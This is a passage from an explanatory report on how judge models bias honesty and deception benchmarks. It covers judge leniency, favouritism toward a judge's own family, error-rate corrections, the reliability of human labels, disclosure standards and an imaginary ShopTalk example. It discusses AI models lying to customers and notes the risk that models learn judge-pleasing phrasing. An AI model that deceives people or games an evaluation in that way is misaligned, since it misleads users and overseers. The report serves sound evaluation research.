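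The 3-point gap is too small to show that Opus is more honest. It is smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs of the audit, and the Grok judge flagged too few conversations to establish a ranking.

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, use a fuller version of this repair for Meta's benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, which five judges score. Their model of a score is:

y = a(θ − b) + γ

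Here y is the score on a log-odds scale, θ is the tested model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, a is how sharply the problem separates stronger models from weaker ones, and γ is the judge's leniency. The five values of γ add up to zero, so a judge more lenient than average has a positive value and a harsher one has a negative value. The five judges' raw scores differed by up to 8.2 percentage points. After the adjustment, using any one judge instead of all five changed a model's rank by at most three places.

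This statistical model has no term for family preference, so it can't remove a bonus that a judge gives only to models from its own developer. Three of the five judges are Google models, so Google's models would keep most of any such bonus. But the judges ranked the tested models almost identically (correlation 0.996), so family preference probably had little effect on these problems.

A severity adjustment works best when a judge is equally harsh towards every model. In *FullFront* (2025), which tests how well models build web pages, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge took between 0.83 and 0.86 points off each of the three leading models, including Claude itself, so adding one constant would correct all three scores. Harshness varies more from model to model in deception scores, because judges may object to different kinds of deception.

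The adjustment also requires judges to grade some of the same answers. With own-family scores left out of the Microsoft table, Grok's 120 conversations are the only ones that both the GPT-5.5 and Opus judges grade, so the direct comparison of their severity depends on that one model. If Grok does more of what the GPT-5.5 judge penalizes, that judge will look harsher than it is, and the correction will be too large. A builder could reduce this risk by having every judge also grade answers from several models unrelated to any of the judges, and using those answers only to measure severity.

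## Checking judges against human labels

To find mistakes that all the judges share, benchmark builders have people label some of the answers. They often summarise the result as the share of answers on which the judge and the people agree. For MASK, Ren and colleagues sampled 150 examples across all their models and types of situation, and labelled by hand every step that a judge performs in the pipeline. The pipeline's final verdicts matched the human ones in 86.4% of cases.

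### What one agreement rate leaves open

With 150 examples, the margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.864 × 0.136 / 150), or 5.5 points, so the true agreement rate probably lies between 81% and 92%. A bigger problem is that each of the 30 models Ren and colleagues tested has only about five examples, perhaps two of them lies. A family with six models would have about 30 examples and a margin of 12 points. If the judges agreed with people on 90% of one family's answers and 80% of another's, this sample probably wouldn't show the difference.

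An agreement rate also doesn't show which way the errors go. If half of a judge's errors are missed lies and half are false alarms, they cancel out and the lie rate is correct. If they are all missed lies, an agreement rate of 86.4% means the lie rate is 13.6 points too low. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that an agreement rate of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the order of two models only if their scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 27.2 points for MASK. Only three of the 45 pairs in the ten-model ranking from Ren and colleagues' main text are that far apart, and all three include Grok 2. The 27.2-point threshold assumes the worst case, in which the judge only misses lies by one model and only raises false alarms about the other, but favouritism would push the errors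 in those directions.

High agreement means even less when lies are rare. On a model that lies in 5% of its answers, a judge that labels everything honest agrees with people 95% of the time and catches no lies. Several recent models have MASK honesty scores of about 95%, so builders can easily run into this problem.

### From error rates to lie rates

Two error rates tell us more than one agreement rate. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are lies, s the share of those lies that the judge catches, and f the share of the other answers that the judge wrongly flags. The judge's flags are a mixture of caught lies and false alarms, so the lie rate it reports is:

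q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose two models each lie in 300 of 1,000 answers, and the judge is related to one of them. The judge wrongly flags 5% of each model's honest answers, or 35 answers. It catches 90% of the unrelated model's lies but only 80% of the related model's. It therefore flags 270 + 35 = 305 answers from the unrelated model and 240 + 35 = 275 from the related one, so the reported lie rates are 30.5% and 27.5%, although both models lie in 30% of their answers.

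If we know s and f, we can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds confidence intervals that account for the limited number of human labels.

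The correction removes favouritism only if it uses the judge's error rates for the model being scored. A builder who pools the human labels from both models in the example will estimate s at 85%.

| | Unrelated model (%) | Related model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True lie rate | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Rate the judge reports | 30.5 | 27.5 |
| Corrected with the pooled s of 85% | 31.9 | 28.1 |
| Corrected with each model's own s | 30.0 | 30.0 |

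The pooled correction slightly widens the gap, because it divides the original 3 points by 0.80. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays valid on a new set of answers if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong, but a judge with a family preference does not meet that condition.

### When a shared correction goes wrong

A shared correction can do much more harm than in this example. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of specialist exam questions with an answer key. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points that excluded Gemma's actual lead.

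The correction failed because it divides by s − f, which measures how well the judge separates the two kinds of answer. In an accuracy test, s − f is the share of right answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies every error. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

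Family preference doesn't explain the judge's original mistake. Fiedler's second judge, Gemma 4 31B, belongs to the same family as Gemma 3 12B and still scored it 11.5 points behind Qwen. Error rates can therefore differ sharply between models for reasons unrelated to family, and a builder who finds such a difference should not assume favouritism caused it.

Fiedler recommends comparing s − f for the two models before sharing a correction between them. The correction shouldn't be shared if s − f clearly differs, and sharing it may still be unsafe if no clear difference is found. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and Mistral Large's s − f did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

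The results in *Confidently Deceptive* call for similar caution. Its judge, GPT-5 Nano, flagged 88.9% of the answers that a majority of human raters considered deceptive and 11.4% of the others. When GPT-OSS-20B answered MASK questions without any instruction to be false or persuasive, GPT-5 Nano flagged only 8% of its answers. Putting these numbers into the formula gives an impossible deception rate of −4.4%, so the judge's error rates on these answers must differ from the measured ones. GPT-5 Nano may be lenient towards GPT-OSS-20B, which is also an OpenAI model. But the raters may instead have labelled a harder mixture of answers, or the measured rates may be off by chance. Human labels for GPT-OSS-20B's own answers would help distinguish between these explanations.

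### The cost of separate error rates

A builder therefore needs error rates for each family to detect favouritism. If s is about 85%, estimating it to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 196, confirmed lies per family. With that many lies from each of two families, a comparison would detect a difference in s between 90% and 80% about four times in five.

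To find 196 lies, people have to read about 650 answers if the model lies in 30% of them, or about 3,900 if it lies in 5%. MASK has only 1,500 situations, in which a model that lies 5% of the time would tell about 75 lies. The builder would therefore have to pool answers from several models in the family or have each model answer repeatedly.

People need to read some of the answers that the judge didn't flag, because s can't be estimated without the lies that the judge missed. Reading only the flagged answers would be quicker, but people can instead read a larger share of the flagged answers than of the unflagged ones, as long as the calculation gives more weight to each unflagged answer they read.

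For models that seldom lie, f matters more than s. If a model lies in 5% of its answers and the judge has an s of 85% and an f of 5%, the judge flags 9% of the answers as lies, and more than half of those flags are false alarms. Overestimating s by 5 points makes the corrected lie rate only 0.3 points too low, while overestimating f by 1 point makes it 1.2 points too low. According to Lee and colleagues' formula for the margin of error, the builder should label about twelve honest answers for every lie in this case. Honest answers are easy to find, but estimating an f of 5% to within 2 points still takes about 460 of them.

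When both models are very honest, a judge would favour its relative mainly through false alarms too. If both lie 5% of the time, a judge that catches 10 percentage points fewer of its relative's lies gives the relative an advantage of only half a point. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of the unrelated model's honest answers and 3% of its relative's gives the relative an advantage of 1.9 points. A validation study that only checks whether the judge catches lies would miss this difference in false alarms.

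*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both error rates in its estimate and has a version for judges whose reliability varies between kinds of output. A benchmark builder could treat each model family as a separate kind, but would still need enough human labels for each family.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's overall rate without using s or f. The judge labels all of a model's answers, people label a random sample of them, and the average difference between the human and judge labels on that sample is added to the judge's overall rate. Suppose the judge flags 27.5% of all the answers. In a sample of 200, people find lies in 30% and the judge flags 27%. The judge's rate is 3 points too low on the sample, so the corrected overall rate is 30.5%.

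These 3 points come from the tested model's own answers, so they include any favouritism, and the correction removes it on average. But every new model needs its own human labels. Fiedler compared several corrections and found that a refined version of this method, which relies less on the judge when the judge is poor, performed best. With Mistral Large as the judge, the refined version still overstated Gemma's lead in biology, at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

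The judge's labels make the human ones go further, but only up to a point. Dorner and colleagues prove that even with unlimited judge labels, the method can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the true labels. If the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the tested model succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most one half and the multiplier is at most 2. In that case, a builder who would otherwise need 400 human labels still needs at least 200, however many answers the judge grades.

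The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Both the true labels and the judge's labels have only two values, such as "lie" and "not a lie".
- People label a random sample of the answers, and the builder doesn't select the most informative ones.
- The estimate must be unbiased, meaning correct on average.
- The judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model's own success rate.

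Dorner and colleagues interpret the last condition as meaning that the judge is no more capable than the tested model. This interpretation makes sense when judging an answer is about as hard as writing one. When judging is much easier, the judge can label answers correctly more often than the model answers correctly, and the saving can be larger. For example, the limit rises from 2 to 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model.

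In an honesty benchmark, this condition has little to do with capability. A model that is honest in 95% of its answers has a "success rate" of 95%, so the limit applies to any judge that agrees with people 95% of the time or less. A weak model can be that honest, and a very capable judge may not agree with people that often. The judge with an s of 85% and an f of 5% agrees with the true labels on 94.5% of this model's answers, and the formula gives a multiplier of 1.6. The same judge has a multiplier of 2.9 for a model that lies in 30% of its answers, so judges save less human work when the model is more honest.

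Dorner and colleagues also measured how much a judge could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on the chatbot test MT-Bench. With yes-or-no labels from the judge, the multiplier exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below 2, especially on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the multiplier, but it stayed below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

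### How reliable people are

All these calculations treat the human labels as correct, but people often disagree about deception. In *Four Bridges*, three people classified 24 of the games. Their agreement after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.71 on the detailed categories and 0.76 on the broader choice between honest, mixed and deceptive. By a common convention, values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions. With so few games, the true agreement could also be considerably higher or lower.

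Small human samples make it hard to choose between judges. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the study of customer-service agents, two people labelled 60 conversations without seeing any judge's verdicts, then settled their disagreements. The researchers split the conversations into two sets of 30. A judge qualified if its chance-corrected agreement with the human labels was at least 0.70 on each set and people rejected no more than 15% of its lie labels. Only two of the five candidates qualified, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

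Gemini 2.5 Flash failed with 0.64 on one set but scored a perfect 1.00 on the other. All three rejected judges agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.1 did on the second set. That set may have suited them better, or 30 conversations may be too few to tell good judges apart.

Human labels can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. *Confidently Deceptive* calculated its judge's error rates without the answers that people had marked as unclear. This is reasonable, since those answers have no agreed label to compare with, but they are probably the hardest to judge.

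A majority vote among people helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli estimated the effective number of votes at 4.0 to 5.8 for the human annotators, depending on the dataset, and 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. Kohli treated the most common human label as the truth, so a mistake that most annotators made would count as correct. People may share more or fewer errors when they judge deception.

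A confident tone is one possible source of shared errors. In *Confidently Deceptive*, people compared pairs of deceptive answers without seeing the model's ratings of how easily it could defend each one. In 78% of cases, they said they would be more likely to follow the answer the model had rated easier to defend. They were choosing advice rather than trying to spot lies, but raters who find an answer persuasive may also be more reluctant to call it deceptive.

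Raters can't check some facts. A person without medical training can't reliably tell whether a model has misstated a drug interaction, and even an expert can't tell whether the error contradicts the model's beliefs. In such cases, ordinary raters may be little better than a model judge. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies to crowdworkers, so if the majority of them are right less often than the tested model, their labels can replace at most half of the expert ones. Builders can reduce the problem by giving raters the relevant facts, as in the customer-service study, and by testing the model's beliefs separately, as in MASK.

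### When a program can decide

A benchmark needs no judge or rater if everything it compares has a fixed form. For instance, the tested model could choose from the same list of answers under pressure and in a neutral setting, and a program could compare the two choices. Lineage can't affect that comparison. But a model that has to choose from a list can't hedge or change the subject, so the test would miss much of what models do under pressure.

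In the customer-service study, a judge has to read the free conversation, but the steps around it require no judgement. A written rule, taken from a law or a retailer's published policy, determines what each customer is owed. The agent answers the neutral question about that entitlement in a fixed format, which a program can check. The program also reads the outcome from the simulated company's records, so an agent that says it has issued a refund gets credit only if it did.

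The researchers also ran the same cases with no incentive to lie, which allows a rough check for false alarms without human labels. Nearly every lie that GPT-5.1 reported there should be either an honest mistake by the agent or an error by the judge. The reported lie rate was at most 2.1% for each of the 16 models with published results. It was zero for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.8, and 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 5, or about three conversations. These figures give no clear sign that GPT-5.1 falsely reports lies more often for Claude models than for GPT models. False alarms could still be more common when agents are under pressure and hedge more.

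Checking for missed lies in the same way requires answers known to be false. A builder could instruct models from each family to state a particular falsehood, have a program confirm that the exact statement appears, and count how often the judge misses it. This would be easy enough to repeat for every family, but lies that a model is instructed to tell are probably more blatant than those it tells to protect a sale, so the test would overstate how well the judge catches lies.

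## What benchmark builders should disclose

Readers can account for a relation between the judge and a tested model only if they know about it. A builder could report most of what readers need in a page or two, but even the most detailed standard described here omits the judge's lineage.

### What existing standards cover

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models, includes detailed rules on judges. If a model graded the answers, the developer must name that model in the report and describe any modifications to it. For full credit, the developer must also include an example of the judge's prompt, say whether each score combined several verdicts, and give a figure for how closely the judge agreed with people or another judge. A developer that never checked its judge can still get full credit by briefly explaining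 why.

McCaslin and colleagues want reports to name the judge partly because automated graders can recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably. But their standard doesn't require reports to disclose how the judge is related to the tested model. Reports must give the institutional affiliation of human graders, but for a model grader they only have to give the base model and any modifications. If the judge is named as GPT-4o, readers can tell which company made it, but not whether the tested model learned from GPT-4o's answers. The first version of the standard also covers only chemical and biological tests, although McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend.

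Documentation for benchmarks is less specific. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) provides a form for describing a benchmark, and none of its 30 fields is for a judge model. A builder could mention the judge under "Methods" or "Validation", and the sample card for a toxicity test lists the test's heavy reliance on automated detection under "Limitations". *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a checklist of 46 good practices, addresses the matter indirectly by emphasizing how easily other people can replicate a benchmark's results, which is hard if they don't know the judge.

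Government guidance gives more advice on checking judges. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* advises evaluators to compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample, check the judge for bias, consider using several judges, and keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's.

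That guidance excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Honesty benchmarks such as MASK are evaluations of this kind, so their builders can borrow the advice, but it isn't written for them. The guidance also recommends using the same graders for every model, which stops differences in severity from distorting a ranking. But if the only judge is related to one of the tested models, using it for all of them leaves any favouritism in place.

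Legal and quasi-legal rules on independence mostly concern people. The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A judge model is neither a person nor an organisation, so the definition doesn't cover it. The code also expects evaluations to be free of methodological flaws that could undermine the results. Its examples include blinding human annotators and rerunning a test with individual parts changed. Swapping the judge model would fit the second example.

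Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Starting in 2028, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent party for what Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a compliance audit. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. That financial rule doesn't cover the judge model either.

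### What developers report about their judges

Developers vary in how much they disclose about judges in their own reports. xAI doesn't state which judge it used to measure the dishonesty rates in its model cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6. If a developer writes only "MASK", readers are left to assume that it used the default judges.

Anthropic launched Petri, its tool for testing model behaviour, in October 2025 and published scores for deception and other behaviours from a trial on 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. The announcement describes the judge's job but doesn't name the model that did it, and refers readers to a technical report for the full method. When a lead is that narrow, the announcement should name the judge alongside the result. Anthropic named the judges in its Petri 2.0 announcement three months later.

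Naming every model takes very little space. *ASSERT*, from Microsoft researchers, records its deception audit in a short text file that names the model used at each stage. Each stage saves its output, so another researcher can name a different judge in the file and rerun only the judging.

### A disclosure list

The following list goes further than these standards. Each item comes with the finding that makes it necessary.

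1. The judge's exact version, settings and prompt. In the Microsoft audit, changing only the standard of evidence clearly moved the score. The settings should include the program that turns the judge's reply into a label. When Berriche and colleagues compared different ways of extracting answers from models' replies to cybersecurity questions, the median effect was only 1.3 points, but the largest was 79.7.

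2. Every other role that a model played, such as drafting the rubric, writing scenarios, playing the user or supplying reference answers. In early trials for *ASSERT*, Grok 4.3 and Kimi 2.6 identified few patterns of deception when they drafted the definition, while Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 produced richer but sometimes idiosyncratic lists. The researchers also warn that errors can be correlated across stages. If one model writes the reference answers and then judges, for example, the same false belief can affect both.

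3. Known lineage between each of these models and each tested model, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. Li and colleagues found that preference leakage can pass through an intermediate model, a link that a family name would not reveal. Allowing "unknown" discourages builders from writing "none" when they mean that nobody has told them.

4. Results under at least one judge with no known link to any tested model. The three judges in the Microsoft audit produced three different rankings. Builders should print each judge's score for each model, since an average hides how far the judges disagreed. The researchers suggest that a gap between two models should probably not decide a release if it is smaller than the shift caused by a reasonable change in the method.

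5. The judge's error rates for each model family, measured against human labels. One pooled rate is not enough, because in Fiedler's test a shared correction made a false gap between two models much wider. The builder should also say how many answers people read and how many lies they found, so that readers can judge how uncertain the rates are.

6. The stored answers and the verdict on each one. As Berriche and colleagues point out, regrading stored answers isolates the effect of the grading step exactly, while generating new answers mixes it with changes in what the model wrote. Overall scores are a poor substitute for individual verdicts, because two judges can give a model nearly the same score while flagging mostly different conversations.

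7. Who ran the test, who paid for it, and when they chose the judge. Because scores can depend heavily on the judge, anyone with an interest in the result has plenty of room to choose. McCaslin and colleagues already ask for the affiliation of a benchmark's designers and for the developer's role in any joint work. Recording the choice of judge before collecting scores would make selective reporting easier to detect.

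A builder short of time should probably start with the first, second and sixth items. These mostly require copying and storage, and they let other people produce much of the rest later. If the answers are lost, nobody can repeat the grading, however carefully the builder described the judge.

### A filled-in example

Suppose a university team builds a benchmark called ShopTalk. In each of its 3,000 situations, a model works as a sales assistant, knows about a fault in a product and answers a customer's question. The team tests three imaginary models, Alder 3, Birch 2 and Cedar 5, each from a different developer. Its disclosure might look like this:

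| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main judge | Alder 3, version of 14 September 2026; temperature 0; one verdict per answer. The release includes the full prompt and the program that reads the verdicts. |
| Other roles for models | Birch 2 drafted the situations, and two people edited all of them. No model played the customer or wrote reference answers. |
| Known lineage | Alder 3 judges itself. Cedar 5's developer says that it trained on text from Birch 2. All other training links: unknown. |
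| Second judge | Dogwood 4, version of 2 August 2026, from a fourth developer. No known link to any tested model; training data unknown. |
| Human labels | Two people each read 700 randomly chosen answers per model without knowing which model wrote them, then settled their disagreements. |
| Stored records | Answers and verdicts for 2,000 situations are public. Researchers can apply for access to the other 1,000. |
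| Who ran and paid | The university ran the test. A foundation paid the human readers, and Alder's developer gave free access to Alder 3. |
| Choice of judges | The team registered both judges before it collected any answers. |

A second table would give the results. "Lies caught" and "false alarms" are the Alder judge's rates on the human sample, and the last column corrects each model's score using the rates for that model.

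| Tested model | Lie rate, Alder judge (%) | Lie rate, Dogwood judge (%) | Lies caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Corrected lie rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 3 | 24.7 | 27.4 | 78 | 4 | 28.0 |
| Cedar 5 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 88 | 6 | 25.0 |
| Birch 2 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 88 | 6 | 30.0 |

Alder 3 looks the most honest when it judges itself, but Cedar 5 looks the most honest when Dogwood is the judge. This may be because the Alder judge is more lenient toward Alder 3. Measured against human labels, it caught 78% of Alder 3's lies and 88% of the other models', and it raised fewer false alarms about Alder 3 than about the others. Correcting Alder 3's measured lying rate of 24.7% for the judge's 78% detection rate and 4% false alarm rate gives (24.7 − 4) / (78 − 4), or 28.0%.

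The corrected rates put Cedar 5 first, but each has a margin of error of just over 3 points. Cedar 5's 3-point lead over Alder 3 could therefore be due to chance, and the team shouldn't name a winner. If the team had published only the first column, readers would have seen Alder 3 in first place with no sign of a problem.

The form also shows a link that remains whichever judge the team uses. Birch 2 wrote the situations and Cedar 5 was trained on Birch 2's text, so the situations may be unusually familiar to Cedar 5. To find out whether this affects the results, the team would have to write new situations with a different model's help and retest all three models.

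### When another organisation runs the test

Changing who runs a test does not by itself change the judge. Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit, after the third version. The stated aim was to keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral and credible.

The transfer lets Meridian Labs decide which situations Petri includes, how its scoring instructions are worded and which judges its documentation recommends. Unlike a company that develops a tested model, Meridian Labs has no model of its own that could benefit from these choices.

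Transferring Petri from Anthropic to Meridian doesn't change a verdict if the judge and its instructions stay the same. If a Claude model grades a Claude transcript too kindly, it will do so no matter who maintains the software. Anthropic can also still choose the judge when it runs Petri on its own models. Petri's new version separates the auditor, which runs the conversation, from the tested model so that users can adjust each independently. This makes it even more important for users to report their choices.

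Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models and published the findings. Anthropic adapted its automated auditing agents to compare the two companies' models. In an exchange like this, a company with a reason to look for faults runs the tests instead of the company that gains most from a good score. The exchange also exposes each model to situations that its developer didn't write and may not have thought of.

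The effect on the judging depends on which models each company uses. If each uses its own model as the judge, the other company's models have a judge from outside their family, which is an improvement. But if either company compares those scores with its own models' scores, only its own models have a related judge.

In the Microsoft audit, the GPT-5.5 and Opus judges each rated their own model well above the other. If two companies each relied on their own judge, both could report in good faith that their own model was clearly more honest.

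Two companies that give each other access to their models could also exchange the stored transcripts. Each company's judge and a third judge from neither company would grade every transcript. The companies could then see whether they disagreed about what the models did or only about how to grade it.

### Secrecy, leaks, cost and withdrawn judges

When developers keep their training data secret, benchmark builders can't fully complete the lineage entry. Writing "unknown" is still useful, because readers might otherwise take a different company name as proof of independence.

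Developers could also answer a narrower question, such as whether they deliberately trained a model on another model's outputs, without revealing the rest of their data. If that answer is commercially sensitive, a third party could confirm it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this arrangement for details that could help someone misuse a model. The developer gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reports that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with such bodies. However, even the developer may not know how much text from other models was in the web pages it collected.

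Developers may later train models on published transcripts. A model could then learn the right answers for particular situations, or the phrasing that a particular judge accepts, without becoming more honest elsewhere. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping a benchmark's questions or answers private to reduce this risk.

A builder can combine privacy with outside checks by publishing some records and giving researchers controlled access to the rest, as in the ShopTalk example. Under the EU code, securely releasing evaluation data and code to the EU's AI Office is one way to show that a result is reproducible. Public files can also contain a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and remove them from their training data, but this only works if developers look for it. When a builder retires a set of situations,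 it can publish all the remaining transcripts with much less risk.

Regrading is usually inexpensive because the answers already exist. ShopTalk has 9,000 answers. If a second judge reads 2,000 tokens per answer, it costs about $90, assuming a price of $5 per million tokens. Long conversations and judges that reason at length would cost more, but a builder can regrade a sample. If two judges disagree on 15% of a model's answers, regrading a random sample of 500 measures the difference between the lie rates they assign to within about 3.4 points. That is enough to detect effects as large as those in the Microsoft audit, but it would miss a bonus of one or two points.

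Human labels cost much more. If reading an answer takes three minutes, two people who each read 2,100 answers will spend 210 hours in total. Builders who can't afford this should state that they haven't measured the judge's error rates, and they should publish the answers so that others can label them. They should also avoid ranking models whose scores are close.

Judges also become unavailable when companies withdraw old models. The US National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) encountered this problem when it tested whether models steered home buyers by race. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA calls the risk a "significant operational challenge", since losing the judge breaks the whole evaluation. It asks for documented procedures for replacing a judge.

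The most useful step is to have the old and new judges grade the same answers before the old judge becomes unavailable. If the new judge labels 4 percentage points more of them as lies, readers can avoid mistaking that difference for a change in the models. Builders who store both the answers and the old judge's verdicts can still make this comparison after the old judge is gone. They can also reduce the risk of losing access to a judge by choosing at least one with openly downloadable weights, since they can keep a copy and run it for as long as they like. An open judge may be less accurate than the best closed one, so it may serve better as a second judge than as the only one.

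### Whether disclosure can make bias worse

Experiments with human advisers show that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar up close suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more if the person's estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high.

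Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those who profited from high estimates suggested about $20 when nobody disclosed their incentive, and about $24 when the estimators knew about it. The estimators discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off and the advisers better off.

The researchers proposed that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount their advice, and that they may feel less guilty about being biased once they have given a warning. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found evidence for both explanations in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

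Neither explanation usually applies to a judge model. The builder writes the disclosure after the judge has finished grading, so the judge can't respond to it. This could change if the builder put the disclosure in the judge's prompt. Chae and colleagues showed that labels about authorship can change a judge's scores, so a builder should keep statements about lineage out of the prompt unless testing their effect.

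A builder who has written "the judge belongs to the same family as two tested models" may feel they have done their duty and make less effort to find another judge. A warning alone also doesn't tell readers how much to discount the scores. The own-judge effect was small in Google's first FACTS panel but large in the Microsoft audit, so readers who guess could easily subtract too little or dismiss a sound score.

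The scores from an unrelated judge and the error rates for each family help with this problem because they give readers an estimate of the bias, not just a warning that it may exist. The people estimating the coins knew that their advisers wanted a high estimate, but had no second adviser to compare them with.

Disclosure can also improve behaviour when people are able to avoid a conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept one. Advisers who had to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down, and their advice was less biased as a result. Benchmark builders can often avoid the conflict too, since replacing the judge may only require changing one line in a file. If they had to print "Alder 3 judges itself" beside their results, some would probably choose another judge.

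None of these experiments involved benchmark builders, and the comparison is weakest when every capable judge has a known or suspected link to some tested model. Builders then can't avoid the conflict, much like the advisers in the coin experiment, so they should publish regraded scores and human labels alongside any statement about lineage.
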